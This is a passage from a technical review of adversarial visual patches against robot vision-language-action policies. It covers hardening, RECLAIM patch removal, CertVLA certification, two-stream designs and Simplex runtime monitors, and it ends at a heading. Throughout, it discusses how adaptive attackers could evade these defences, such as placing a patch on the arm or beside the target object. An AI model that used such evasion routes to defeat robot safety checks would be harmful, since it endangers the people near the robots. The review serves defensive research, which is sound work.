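Zhang and colleagues measured the 71.4% under an adaptive attack, recomputing the attention patch with full access to the hardened model. This is much better evidence than a test with an old patch. But the new patch was still designed to attract attention, which the model had just been trained to resist. An attack with a different goal, such as changing the action directly, might do better, and the team leaves adaptive attacks by outsiders to future work.

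They also tested a real PiPER arm on three tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition. A printed patch cut average success from 72.0% to 23.0%, and the hardened policy reached 65.0% with the same patch in view. In *VLAGuard*, a study of 2,000 trials, Yin and Zhang (2026) added a term that keeps attention stable from frame to frame and reached 67.4% over five tasks. The simulations suggest that hardening lowers success only slightly on clean scenes, but neither study checked this by running the hardened policy on the real robot without a patch.

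Hardening a policy against visual attack also does little to protect it from other faults. *RobustVLA* (2025) compares VLA models under 17 disturbances to their images, instructions, actions and surroundings, and reports that models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other types.

### Reusing robustness from another task

Retraining is expensive if the owner has to repeat it for every new job. In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, showed that a policy can borrow robustness from policies for other tasks. If θ is the list of an encoder's weights before adversarial training and θ<sup>R</sup> the list afterwards, the training amounts to an update

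Δ = θ<sup>R</sup> − θ

The team adds this update to the encoder of a policy for a different task, without adversarial training on that task. The two encoders must share an architecture and starting weights, because otherwise the numbers in Δ would not correspond to the same weights in both.

When several updates are available, averaging them can produce a vector shorter than the originals. The updates learned on the Spatial and Object suites were almost at right angles, with a cosine of only 0.094. Their average had a length of 7.84, while the originals had a mean length of 10.60. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average but rescale its length to 10.60.

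The test used OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in both camera views. On the Goal suite, success under attack rose from 22.2% without a defence to 76.6% with the plain average and 95.4% with the stretched one. On Long, the figures were 10.0%, 62.0% and 79.4%. Clean success stayed at 97.2% on Goal and fell from 93.2% to 92.4% on Long. A longer update isn't always better. Doubling the plain average gave worse results under attack than using it unchanged, and clean success on Long fell to 76.8%.

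Those tests used patches computed against the undefended policies. When the team recomputed the patches against the defended policies, those policies' success rates fell to 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long. Policies trained directly on the target task fell similarly, to 85.4% and 43.8%, so borrowing does not explain the drop.

A borrowed update also keeps the weaknesses of the training that produced it. In tests on the older OpenVLA under the attention patch, updates from EDPA training gave success rates of only 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long. Updates from the attention-based training gave 71.8% and 43.2%.

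On a real PiPER arm controlled by π0, a printed EDPA patch cut average success on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. Updates borrowed from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on the task itself did only slightly better, at 48.5%. The team does not say that it recomputed the printed patches against the defended policy, so success may well be lower than 45.8% against an attacker who knows about the defence.

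### Finding and removing the patch

An owner who cannot retrain the policy can try to clean its images, but the simplest filters hardly help. Wang and colleagues computed patches from only the first frames of a run, then tested JPEG compression and Gaussian blur separately on the attacked images. Average attack success was 81.0% without filtering, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blur, although the team had not designed the patches to survive filtering. Both filters mainly remove fine detail, and a patch 42 pixels wide probably keeps enough of its coarser pattern to work.

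Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own responses to locate a patch and choose how to remove it. Their software first looks for regions that attract attention steadily over time. The robot's arm does this too, so the software computes from the joint angles where the arm should appear and gives those regions less weight. (Wang and colleagues use joint angles in a similar way to detect an attack.)

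For up to five suspicious regions, RECLAIM then tries nine edits, such as greying the region out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It runs the policy on each edited image and scores the edit by

*J* = *r* + 0.3 Δ*H* / (*s* + |Δ*H*|)

Here *r* is the fraction by which the edit reduces attention to the region, Δ*H* is the reduction in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and *s* is a scale taken from normal images. An edit qualifies only if a different type of edit in the same place leaves attention to the rest of the scene much the same. If no edit qualifies, the policy receives the original image. RECLAIM repeats the full search every 20 control steps and normally keeps the chosen edit between searches.

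The defense raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from zero to 52.9% against the action-error patches from the 2024 study. Its success rate was between 38.3% and 54.6% against three other attacks. All the patches were 50 by 50 pixels.

RECLAIM sometimes removes things that the policy needs. Without a patch, overall success barely changed, from 68.8% to 67.5%, but on the Long suite it fell from 50% to 30%. That suite had only 20 clean runs, so the drop could be partly chance. However, success on Long also fell, by 25 points, in the larger tests with harmless squares, which suggests that the drop is real.

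It also raises the average time per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds, mostly because of the full searches, which take about 5.9 seconds each. A simulation can be paused during a search, but a real arm would have to stop or keep following old commands.

Zhu and colleagues prepared all their patches in advance and report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method might put a sticker on the arm itself, where the software discounts attention as normal. Until someone tests this, the 52.9% figure is weaker evidence than the results of the training studies that recomputed their patches.

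### Certifying an action with masks

A better patch could lower any of the success rates reported so far. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to prove a result that holds for all patches up to a certain size. They assume that the attacker can change pixels only inside one connected region per camera image, and that the region fits into a square of *P* by *P* pixels. The region may contain any pattern and may move between images.

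CertVLA covers parts of the image with square masks of side *M*, spaced *s* pixels apart. Every permitted patch fits completely under at least one mask if

*P* ≤ *M* − *s* + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide if neighboring masks are offset by at most 38 pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel image then needs 25 masks, in five rows of five. One of them removes the patch, but the robot cannot identify which one.

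For image labels, the earlier defence PatchCleanser checks whether predictions from differently masked images agree. Robot actions are continuous numbers, so requiring exact agreement would be too strict. Lu and colleagues therefore require the predictions only to be close enough. Let *A<sub>i</sub>* be the action chunk that the policy predicts with mask *i* in place, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* the chunk it predicts with mask *j* added. For each action value, they divide the difference between the two by the largest difference possible from *A<sub>i</sub>*. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change from 0.2 to 0.5 counts as 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The distance *d*(*A<sub>ij</sub>*, *A<sub>i</sub>*) is the average over all action values and all the steps the robot will execute.

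Some pairs of masks change the action even without an attack, for instance by hiding the cup. The team therefore measures each pair's usual effect *Q<sub>ij</sub>*, the 95th percentile of the distance in clean runs. CertVLA accepts *A<sub>i</sub>* if

*d*(*A<sub>ij</sub>*, *A<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ τ *Q<sub>ij</sub>* for every second mask *j*

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The tolerance τ comes from a separate set of clean runs. For each run, the team finds the smallest τ at which every image has at least one acceptable *A<sub>i</sub>*, then sorts these values and picks one. Their choice gives a new clean run a guaranteed probability of at least 50% of passing. A larger τ would let more clean runs pass but also allow larger differences between actions.

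For the proof, suppose *A<sub>i</sub>* has passed. Some second mask *j*\* covers the whole patch, so the image with masks *i* and *j*\* contains no attacked pixels. The policy's prediction from that image is therefore the same as its prediction from the clean scene with the same two masks. *A<sub>i</sub>* agreed with the predictions for all second masks, including *j*\*, so it lies within τ*Q<sub>ij</sub>*\* of that clean prediction. The robot then executes *A<sub>i</sub>*, even though the patch may have been visible when the policy computed it.

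CertVLA repeats the test each time the policy produces a new chunk, and certifies the episode only if every chunk passes. The clean prediction in the proof always refers to the position the robot has reached, so the argument still applies after earlier actions have moved the arm. If no candidate passes, CertVLA marks the episode as uncertified but keeps the robot running, executing the candidate with the lowest disagreement found so far.

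With *K* masks, the published procedure calls the model between *K* + 2 and *K*² + *K* + 1 times for each new chunk. For 25 masks, that means 27 to 651 calls, which would take between 4.5 and about 108 seconds if the model ran them one after another at six calls a second. For the 64 masks used in some of the tests, the maximum is 4,161 calls. Running calls in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware.

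The table gives average success rates on LIBERO. "Certified" counts only the successful episodes in which every chunk passed. The texture attack covers an object's surface with an adversarial pattern.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
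| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These figures are impressive, but the patches and textures came from older attacks that were not designed to defeat CertVLA. An attacker who adapts to CertVLA cannot forge a certificate with a patch inside the size limit, but may be able to prevent one from being issued. When the first mask covers the patch, every prediction made with that mask uses only clean pixels, so the attacker cannot change it. However, a clean image needs only one acceptable mask, and that mask may not cover the place where the attacker puts the patch. The attacker could put the patch right beside the cup, where any mask that covers the patch also hides the cup and makes the policy's predictions inconsistent.

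The main results don't include attack-free runs with the defence on, so its effect on ordinary work is unclear. Larger masks lowered both the overall and the certified success rates under attack, presumably because they hid more of the scene. On a real robot doing a single pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. CertVLA raised the result with a patch to 6 of 10, with 3 certified, but a difference of two trials could easily be due to chance.

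### What the certificate leaves out

If a patch is larger than *P*, there may be no mask that removes it completely. The masked predictions could still agree, and if they did, CertVLA would issue an invalid certificate. Two stickers far apart cause the same problem.

The limit is also measured in pixels, but a printed sticker has a fixed physical size, so it covers more pixels as the camera gets closer. A sticker of width *w* at distance *z* from a camera appears about *fw*/*z* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 200, a 5 cm sticker is 20 pixels wide at half a metre and 50 pixels wide at 20 cm. If *P* is 38, a wrist camera that comes within about 26 cm of the sticker is no longer protected. The 50-by-50-pixel patches common in simulated attacks would already exceed that limit.

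Even within the limit, the certificate shows only that two predictions match. In the kitchen example, a person's hand might be just beyond the cup. If the policy never learned to avoid hands, it may move towards this one with or without a patch. The masked predictions would then agree, and CertVLA would certify a movement into the hand. Two masks might also hide the hand from a policy that would otherwise have avoided it.

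Averaging can also hide a large error in one action value. If six of an arm's seven values match perfectly but the gripper command is the exact opposite throughout the chunk, the distance is only 1/7, or about 0.14. Depending on the tolerance for that pair of masks, CertVLA may accept the action, even though opening the gripper instead of closing it could drop the cup.

To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues add to the certificate the assumption that every run whose actions stay within the tolerance completes the task. That assumption may be reasonable for putting a block in a wide box, but much less so for stacking one block on another. Keeping the arm away from the hand still requires a separate distance check, for example with verified bounds on a state estimator.

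## Do separate pathways for recognising and for acting escape illusions?

People can misjudge the size of an object and still open their fingers by about the right amount to pick it up. Some neuroscientists explain this by proposing that the brain guides movement through a separate visual pathway, and roboticists have begun to copy the idea. The human evidence is weaker than often assumed, because at least one well-known illusion does seem to change the grip, and researchers disagree about why others don't. In robots, a second visual stream has helped with moving objects and unfamiliar scenes. But Cortical Policy, a two-stream design from 2026, merges its streams before it selects an action, so neither stream can block what the robot does.

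### Two visual pathways and patient DF

Signals from the eyes mostly pass through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and then follow two main routes. The ventral stream leads to the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream leads to the posterior parietal cortex, near the top of the brain. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed in 1992 that the ventral stream serves recognition and conscious perception, while the dorsal stream guides movement. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a mug. The ventral stream represents it as a mug near the laptop, a description that stays true when the eyes move and can be stored in memory. The dorsal stream represents the distance and angle from the hand to the handle, which the brain must keep updating as the hand moves.

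Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe patient DF as a key source of evidence for the proposal. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged ventral areas on both sides of her brain. According to the review *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, DF could no longer recognise shapes, objects or faces but could still move through cluttered spaces and grasp things. In the best-known test, experimenters set a slot at different angles. DF could not match the angle by turning a card held at a distance, but she turned her hand correctly as she reached to post the card through the slot.

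Patients with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the parietal part of the dorsal stream, have the opposite problem. They can describe what they see but reach and grasp badly. Neurologists call this contrast a double dissociation, and it is better evidence for two systems than either condition alone. If grasping were simply the easier task, brain damage should not impair it while sparing the ability to describe objects.

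DF's skill has limits. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that DF grasps simple shapes as accurately as a healthy person but does much worse when the shape needs more complex analysis or after a delay between seeing the object and reaching for it. The review infers that the dorsal stream has no memory of the object and needs the ventral stream for such tasks. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* reports that removing touch feedback from a natural grasping task makes the grasps resemble pantomime.

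DF's brain damage may not be confined to the ventral stream either. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that DF reaches and grasps poorly when the target is at the edge of vision. They suggest that some movements may require an intact ventral stream, or that a small lesion in DF's parietal cortex may have harmed the dorsal stream too. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* counts more than 45 published studies comparing DF's perception and movement, but they all concern the same unusual brain. *Interactions between dorsal and ventral streams for controlling skilled grasp* discusses anatomical connections between the two streams in healthy brains, so the streams may not work independently even if they do different jobs.

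### The Ebbinghaus experiment

Researchers can use illusions to test the proposal in healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. If the dorsal stream computes size separately, the illusion might change the size people report without changing how far they open their fingers to grasp the disc.

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with thin solid discs that people could pick up. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants first judged whether pairs of discs looked the same size. This showed how large a real difference each person needed for the two discs to look equal.

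In the main task, some pairs of discs differed in size but looked the same, and others were the same size but looked different. Half the participants picked up the left disc if the sizes looked the same and the right disc if they looked different. The other half followed the opposite rule. Each choice therefore showed whether the discs looked the same size to that person. The researchers also measured the maximum grip aperture, which is the widest gap between finger and thumb during the reach. The hand reaches this aperture before it touches the disc, so feeling the disc on that trial could not have corrected it.

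People's choices followed the illusion, while their grips were closer to the real sizes. Briscoe (2014), in *Do intentions for action penetrate visual experience?*, describes the illusion's effect on grip as significantly smaller than its effect on conscious estimates. Smeets, Pennekamp and colleagues (2022), in *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions*, point out that the effect on grip was still about 65% of the effect on perceptual matching. The original data therefore do not support the many later papers that cited the experiment as proof that grasping is immune to the illusion.

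When two equal discs looked different, people picked up the one that the rule assigned to "different", and even a perfectly accurate grip would not have corrected that choice. A robot that copied this division between recognising and acting could likewise choose the wrong object and grip it accurately.

### Were the two effects comparable?

Pavani and colleagues in 1999, and Franz and colleagues in 2000, argued that the 1995 experiment exaggerated the gap between perception and grasping. Its judgement task made people compare two discs directly. The small circles make one disc look larger, the large circles make the other look smaller, and comparing the discs adds a further apparent difference. A grasp involves only one disc, so this further difference may not affect it.

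There is also a problem of scale. People do not open their fingers by a full extra millimetre for each extra millimetre of object. Smeets and colleagues put the increase at about 0.8 millimetres. If *s* is this slope, a brain that used a single estimate of size for both tasks would produce

grip effect / judgement effect = *s*(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

With *s* = 0.8, the ratio is 0.65 when *c* is about 23% of *a* + *b*, so a fairly modest contrast effect could produce the 1995 result without a second visual pathway. This arithmetic shows only that the explanation is possible, but the explanation also has experimental support. Smeets and colleagues report that with a better-matched judgement task, the perceptual effect shrinks to the size of the effect on grip.

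In a replication across several laboratories, published in 2016, Kopiske and colleagues showed people one disc with its circles at a time. The illusion affected grip and judgement by comparable amounts. Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, call the effect on grip convincing and report that the two effects were correlated, as one would expect if both came from the same source.

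In their replication, Kopiske and colleagues also examined an earlier suggestion that the hand avoids the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles, even when they are only drawn. This could change the grip without changing perceived size. They found that obstacle avoidance could not explain the illusion's effect on grip.

Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Modal and amodal cognition*, also conclude that the illusion affects grasping and perception to a similar degree. Franz co-wrote both this review and the replication, so the review does not independently confirm the replication. Smeets's team agrees too, which is stronger evidence because they reject Franz's view that perceived size controls the grip.

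Defenders of the two-pathway account object to the single-disc design. Whitwell and colleagues argue that conscious perception compares objects across a whole scene, so removing the second disc takes away part of what the ventral stream normally does. On that view, the design makes the illusion's effects on perception and action similar by weakening the perceptual effect, so the similarity does not show that the brain uses the same size estimate for both.

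### Positions instead of size

In 1999, Jeroen Smeets and Eli Brenner proposed that the brain sends the thumb to one point on an object's surface and the finger to another, without using the object's size. The opening between thumb and finger results from the two movements. An object's size equals the distance between its edges, but the brain may estimate size and edge positions separately, and its estimates need not agree. An illusion could then make a bar look longer without changing where its ends appear to be.

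Some earlier results fit this account. The Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one object look longer than another, changes how hard people grip and lift an object but not how far they open their fingers as they reach for it. Lifting force depends on how heavy the object seems, which depends on its apparent size, whereas finger opening would depend on positions.

The 2020 experiment tested the account with 19 people and wooden bars between 1.5 and 5 cm long. The researchers placed each bar on a printed four-sided figure and used dots on the bar to strengthen the illusion. They chose this display because earlier tests on paper had shown that it changes a bar's apparent length but not the apparent positions of its ends. On each trial, participants adjusted a line on a laptop to match the bar and then picked the bar up. A board hid the hand for the first 80% of its path.

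The illusion changed judged length by about 10% but had no detectable effect on grip, for short or long bars. People whose judgements changed more did not show larger changes in grip. If perceived size had controlled grip, grip should have changed along with judged length.

The hand came into view shortly before the grip reached its widest point, so participants could in principle have corrected their grip by eye. Smeets and colleagues consider this unlikely because the hand had been visible for less than 200 milliseconds by then, and such corrections take longer. They also measured the grip earlier, while the hand was still hidden. An uncorrected illusion should have produced a difference of about 2 mm there, but they found 0.3 mm. The standard error was 1.3 mm, so this check cannot rule out a 2 mm effect, and the timing argument is stronger.

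The 2022 experiment instead changed apparent positions without changing apparent size. Twelve people touched a cube with either the thumb or the index finger while looking through prisms. The prisms made the cube appear about 5 cm to the left for one digit and about 5 cm to the right for the other. With practice, people learned to correct each digit separately. They then looked at objects without the prisms and held finger and thumb apart to show how large each object seemed. Later in the session, they practised with the shifts reversed and repeated the size task.

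In an earlier experiment with eight people, this kind of training changed the grip in real grasps by 1.2 cm. In the newer experiment, where people only indicated size, the change was −0.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. The training had therefore altered where the digits went without altering how large the object looked. These were separate experiments with few participants, and in the newer one each person trained in both directions in a single session. But Smeets and colleagues argue that anything left over from the first direction could have reduced the effect but not abolished it.

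This account could also explain the Ebbinghaus results. In tests on paper, Smeets and Brenner had found that the Ebbinghaus illusion, unlike most size illusions, changes apparent positions as well as apparent size. It should therefore change the grip, as the replication found, while the display with the bars should not. The explanation is not circular, because they measured the shift in positions separately from grasping. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line, is harder to explain. It also seems to affect the grip, so for the account to hold, it would have to shift apparent positions too or change the grip in some other way.

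### Gaze and two-handed grasps

Whitwell and colleagues, who include Goodale, returned to the original two-disc display to test the objection about comparison. If that objection is right, people should look back and forth between the discs when they judge size but mainly at one disc when they grasp it. The team recruited 24 people and tracked their eyes and hands, though the statistical tests correspond to 19. Participants chose a disc by pressing a key, picking it up, or holding finger and thumb apart to show its size.

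On average, two discs had to differ by 2.6 mm to look equal. The finger-and-thumb estimates showed an illusion of about this strength, but the grasps showed no detectable effect. Given the slope of 0.84 in this experiment, a grip that followed perceived size should have changed by about 2.2 mm. The team corrected both measures for their different slopes, as Franz had recommended, and reached the same conclusion.

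Eye movements did not explain the difference. Before moving to give a finger-and-thumb estimate, people looked from one disc to the other least often and spent the largest share of the time looking at the target disc. According to the objection, this should have weakened the illusion in the estimates, but the illusion remained strong. During the movement, gaze did not differ significantly between grasping and estimating.

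This is good evidence against an explanation based on where people look. It is weaker evidence against the broader objection, because a second disc seen in the corner of the eye could still affect a task that involves judging size.

*A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (Ozana and Ganel, 2020) reports experiments in which real size and illusory size conflicted. In one, two rods, 21 and 22 cm long, lay on a Ponzo background that made the shorter rod look longer. One group picked up a rod between the index fingers of both hands, and another held their fingers apart to show its length. A second experiment used solid fan-shaped pieces in a Wundt–Jastrow illusion, in which two similar curved shapes placed side by side appear to differ in length.

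The researchers analysed only trials in which people misjudged which object was longer. They also left out the farther object, because the nearer one could get in the way of the hands. The table gives the average distance between the fingers, with the shorter object first. For grasping, this is the widest distance during the reach.

| Display | Real lengths | Grasping | Showing the length |
|---|---|---|---|
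| Ponzo | 210 and 220 mm | 253 and 260 mm (14 people) | 215 and 205 mm (13 people) |
| Same rods, plain background | 210 and 220 mm | 260 and 267 mm (same 14 people) | Not tested |
| Wundt–Jastrow | 175 and 185 mm | 219 and 224 mm (13 people) | 186 and 171 mm (9 people) |

People opened their hands wider for the longer object even though they had just judged it to be the shorter one. In the Ponzo experiment, the 7 mm difference was the same with and without the illusion. A mismatch in scale cannot explain these results, because it could shrink the illusion's effect on the grip but not reverse it.

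However, participants could see their hands throughout the reach and may have adjusted them by sight. Earlier studies, in which people picked up a small object with each hand, had mixed results. One found no effect of the Müller-Lyer illusion, while another found an effect only when participants could no longer see their hands. In a third, the Ebbinghaus illusion affected two-handed grasps only when the lift was difficult.

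The Ponzo result also does not distinguish between the two main theories. A separate dorsal estimate of size would predict it, but so would Smeets and Brenner's account, because they hold that the illusion changes apparent size but not apparent positions.

### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about whether the Ebbinghaus illusion changes people's grip when they can see two discs. Whitwell and colleagues found no effect, but one appears in the 1995 data and, with single discs, in the replication. For several other illusions, most teams find little or no effect on grip as long as people can see what they are doing, but researchers disagree about why. Action may have a separate pathway, or grasping may use positions while the illusion alters only size.

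Illusions can also affect actions when people lose sight of the target. Smeets and colleagues cite an experiment in which a version of the diagonal illusion clearly affected grip after researchers blocked all vision at the start of the movement. They suggest that information about positions fades quickly, so the brain then relies more on size. If they are right, any protection from illusions depends on fresh visual information, and a movement planned from an old image would lack it. The effect resembles DF's difficulty with delays.

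Under Weber's law, the uncertainty of a judgement grows in proportion to the size being judged. Early studies found that judgements of size followed this law but grips did not, which suggested that the two are processed separately. Kaup and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of this literature which found that grasping also follows the law once methodological problems are corrected.

### Robots with two visual streams

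*Cortical Policy* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot policy modelled on the two pathways. The policy extends RVT-2, an earlier policy that relies on fixed views of the workspace. The static stream, the counterpart of the ventral pathway, receives three such views, from the front, top and right. Training encourages this stream to compute matching features for the same physical point in all three views.

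The dynamic stream, the counterpart of the dorsal pathway, receives a view that moves with the robot's wrist. It uses a network that other researchers had trained to predict where people look in first-person videos. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 3,600 simulated videos to find the gripper in the image, then kept its weights fixed while they trained the rest of the policy.

In simulation, the two streams share four cameras that record colour and depth. Software combines their data into a cloud of 3D points and draws all four views from it, so a false surface in the cloud could appear in both streams. The real robot has two fixed cameras for the static stream and wrist cameras for the dynamic one, but they all film the same table, so one printed patch could be visible in both streams.

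The policy combines the streams before it chooses an action. For each view, it computes a set of features and a heatmap of likely gripper positions. It projects the four heatmaps back into 3D space and moves the gripper to the point with the highest score. An action head, the part of the network that outputs the movement, then uses features from all four views to set the gripper's rotation, whether it opens or closes, and a collision indicator.

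On 18 simulated tasks without added disturbances, Cortical Policy succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for RVT-2. Most of this gain came from better training of the static stream, which reached 80.1% alone. The dynamic stream helped more on COLOSSEUM, a benchmark that changes the scene in ways the policy has not seen in training. There, the improved static stream averaged 63.8% alone and 69.9% with the dynamic stream. The table compares success rates on some of the COLOSSEUM changes, averaged over up to four tasks.

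| Change to the scene | RVT-2 | Cortical Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting objects | 60.4% | 83.1% |
| Camera position | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Table texture | 54.4% | 75.0% |
| Light colour | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Table colour | 42.3% | 46.7% |
| All changes at once | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The other changes were to the colour, texture and size of the objects, the background, and the original tasks, which were varied. With everything changed at once, the second stream brought no benefit on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. Cortical Policy succeeded in 36% of the cup-stacking trials, compared with 4% for RVT-2, but never placed the wine bottle, which RVT-2 did in 44% of its trials.

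The clearest benefit came on a real robot, when researchers moved a block while the arm was reaching for it or about to stack another block on it. Cortical Policy succeeded in 80% of trials, while policies with only fixed views never succeeded. Each task had only 10 trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A view from the moving wrist can therefore help a robot respond when an object moves, one of the functions Goodale and Milner assign to the dorsal stream.

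None of these tests was adversarial, because the researchers did not look for new colours, objects or camera positions that would make this policy fail. OpenVLA coped with random noise but not with optimised patches, so good results on ordinary disturbances are weak evidence of how Cortical Policy would perform under attack.

Zhang and Deng propose a related design for future robots. A slow encoder would supply detail for recognition and planning, while a fast one would process every camera frame and send motion information to the part of the policy that controls the arm. Many current VLA models execute half a second to two seconds of movement based on one image, whereas a person starts to correct a reach about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the target moves. A faster encoder could narrow that gap. But a patch taped to the table appears in every frame, so processing images more often does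 not by itself reveal that they are misleading.

The proposal is a hypothesis with no robot experiment to support it, and both encoders feed into one model. Zhang and Deng acknowledge but set aside neuroscientists' dispute over how cleanly the two human streams divide recognition from control. A robot can benefit from a fast encoder even if the theory that inspired it is wrong, but the dispute matters more if someone cites the human brain as evidence that such a robot would withstand illusions.

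### Why two merged streams are not a check

A policy that merges two streams can be written as

*A* = *h*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*I*<sub>1</sub>), *f*<sub>2</sub>(*I*<sub>2</sub>))

where *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> are the images for the two streams, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the networks that process them, and *h* is the action head. An attacker who wants to change the action *A* does not have to make both streams wrong. A large enough change in one may be sufficient, or smaller changes in both may add up. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the action through both streams and optimise the combined effect.

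A patch in one view could mislead Cortical Policy even when its other three views are right. Suppose, as a simplification, that the policy adds the heatmap scores from its four views, and that each view gives the correct position a score of 0.3, for a total of 1.2. If a patch makes one view score the correct position 0 and a false position 1.0, the correct position's total falls to 0.9 and the policy chooses the false one. The policy has no rule for discounting a view that conflicts with the other three.

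Attacks on π0, which also combines several camera views, suggest that this is a practical concern. Tae and Lee's patch made almost every task fail, even though it appeared only in the wrist view. Yang and colleagues' patterned ball did less harm when fewer cameras could see it, so extra views can still help, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular movement.

The human pathways also share an input, since both receive most of their signals through the primary visual cortex. Smeets and colleagues suggest that the Ebbinghaus illusion arises at a processing stage common to size and position, while the illusion with the bars arises later and affects only size. If they are right, separate processing protects a movement only from errors that arise after the split. An adversarial patch is in the scene before any processing begins, so it can affect every stream whose camera can see it.

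Cortical Policy's dynamic stream estimates the gripper's position from the image. Comparing this estimate with the joint angles could reveal a patch, as in the defence by Wang, Li and Xu. The policy instead passes the estimate to the action head along with everything else. To act as a check, the comparison would have to run outside the action head and be able to stop the arm.

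## How does a separately checked action channel work?

The best-known design for a checked action channel, called Simplex, lets an unverified controller run a machine for as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over safely. A monitor checks this many times a second and switches to the verified controller before recovery becomes impossible. The safety guarantee requires accurate measurements to reach the monitor, but it holds however the unverified controller works or fails, so in principle that controller could be a VLA model with an adversarial patch in view. A group led from the University of Illinois has applied the idea to cars whose neural networks overlook an obstacle, with good results within narrow limits. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and the emergency response is to brake.

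### Using a controller that nobody can verify

Lui Sha, who introduced Simplex, explains its principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). In the example, engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program behind a small piece of verified software, which lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

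Nobody can check in a single pass whether a motor command is the right one for fetching a cup. The monitor in a Simplex system instead checks whether the fallback controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to test. If it could, the command goes to the motors, whether or not it is a good way to fetch the cup.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and tuned for performance. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which engineers had understood for more than 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

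Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without shutting down the equipment. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) on a machine that deposits thin films during chip manufacturing. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The new, untested controller can be a neural network.

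### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor must not wait until the machine is about to break the safety rule, because by then the fallback may be unable to prevent it. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* calls a state recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. A switching state is a recoverable state from which the main policy might reach an unrecoverable one before the monitor's next check. The monitor has to hand over control as soon as it finds the machine in a switching state.

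In the kitchen example, the gripper must stay 10 cm from a person's hand and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If *g* is the gap and *v* the speed of approach, a state is recoverable when

*g* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 10 cm

At 1 metre per second, braking takes 10 cm, so the gap must be at least 20 cm. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, a command that keeps the speed constant moves the gripper another 10 cm before the next check, so the monitor must switch once the gap falls below 30 cm. A monitor that can't read the command has to allow for the worst one. An arm that could accelerate at 5 metres per second squared would cover 12.5 cm before the next check and reach 1.5 metres per second, which takes 22.5 cm to brake, so the monitor would have to switch at 45 cm. Reading each command before the motors execute it lets the policy keep control for another 15 cm.

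Yang and colleagues prove step by step that the switching rule is safe. The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor computes every state that the machine could reach before the next check. The main policy keeps control only if none of those states is unsafe and every state possible at the next check is recoverable. The machine is therefore in a recoverable state at every check, and if either condition fails, the fallback takes over from that state.

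Working out which states are recoverable is harder. Yang and colleagues do this with a barrier certificate, a function *B*(*x*) that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the fallback is in control. A machine that starts with *B* ≤ 0 therefore cannot reach an unsafe state under the fallback. Numerical software searches for such a function, and a separate logic solver checks the result in case rounding errors have made it invalid.

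Their two case studies were a water tank, with one continuous variable, and a car approaching a stop sign, with two. An arm with seven joints has 14 continuous variables, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting those for the cup or the hand. Engineers can instead use a smaller region that they can prove recoverable, but the monitor will then interrupt the policy more often. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* reduces these interruptions by doing part of the calculation while the machine runs. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs the fallback controllers to keep the machine safe over the largest possible region.

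### What the guarantee assumes

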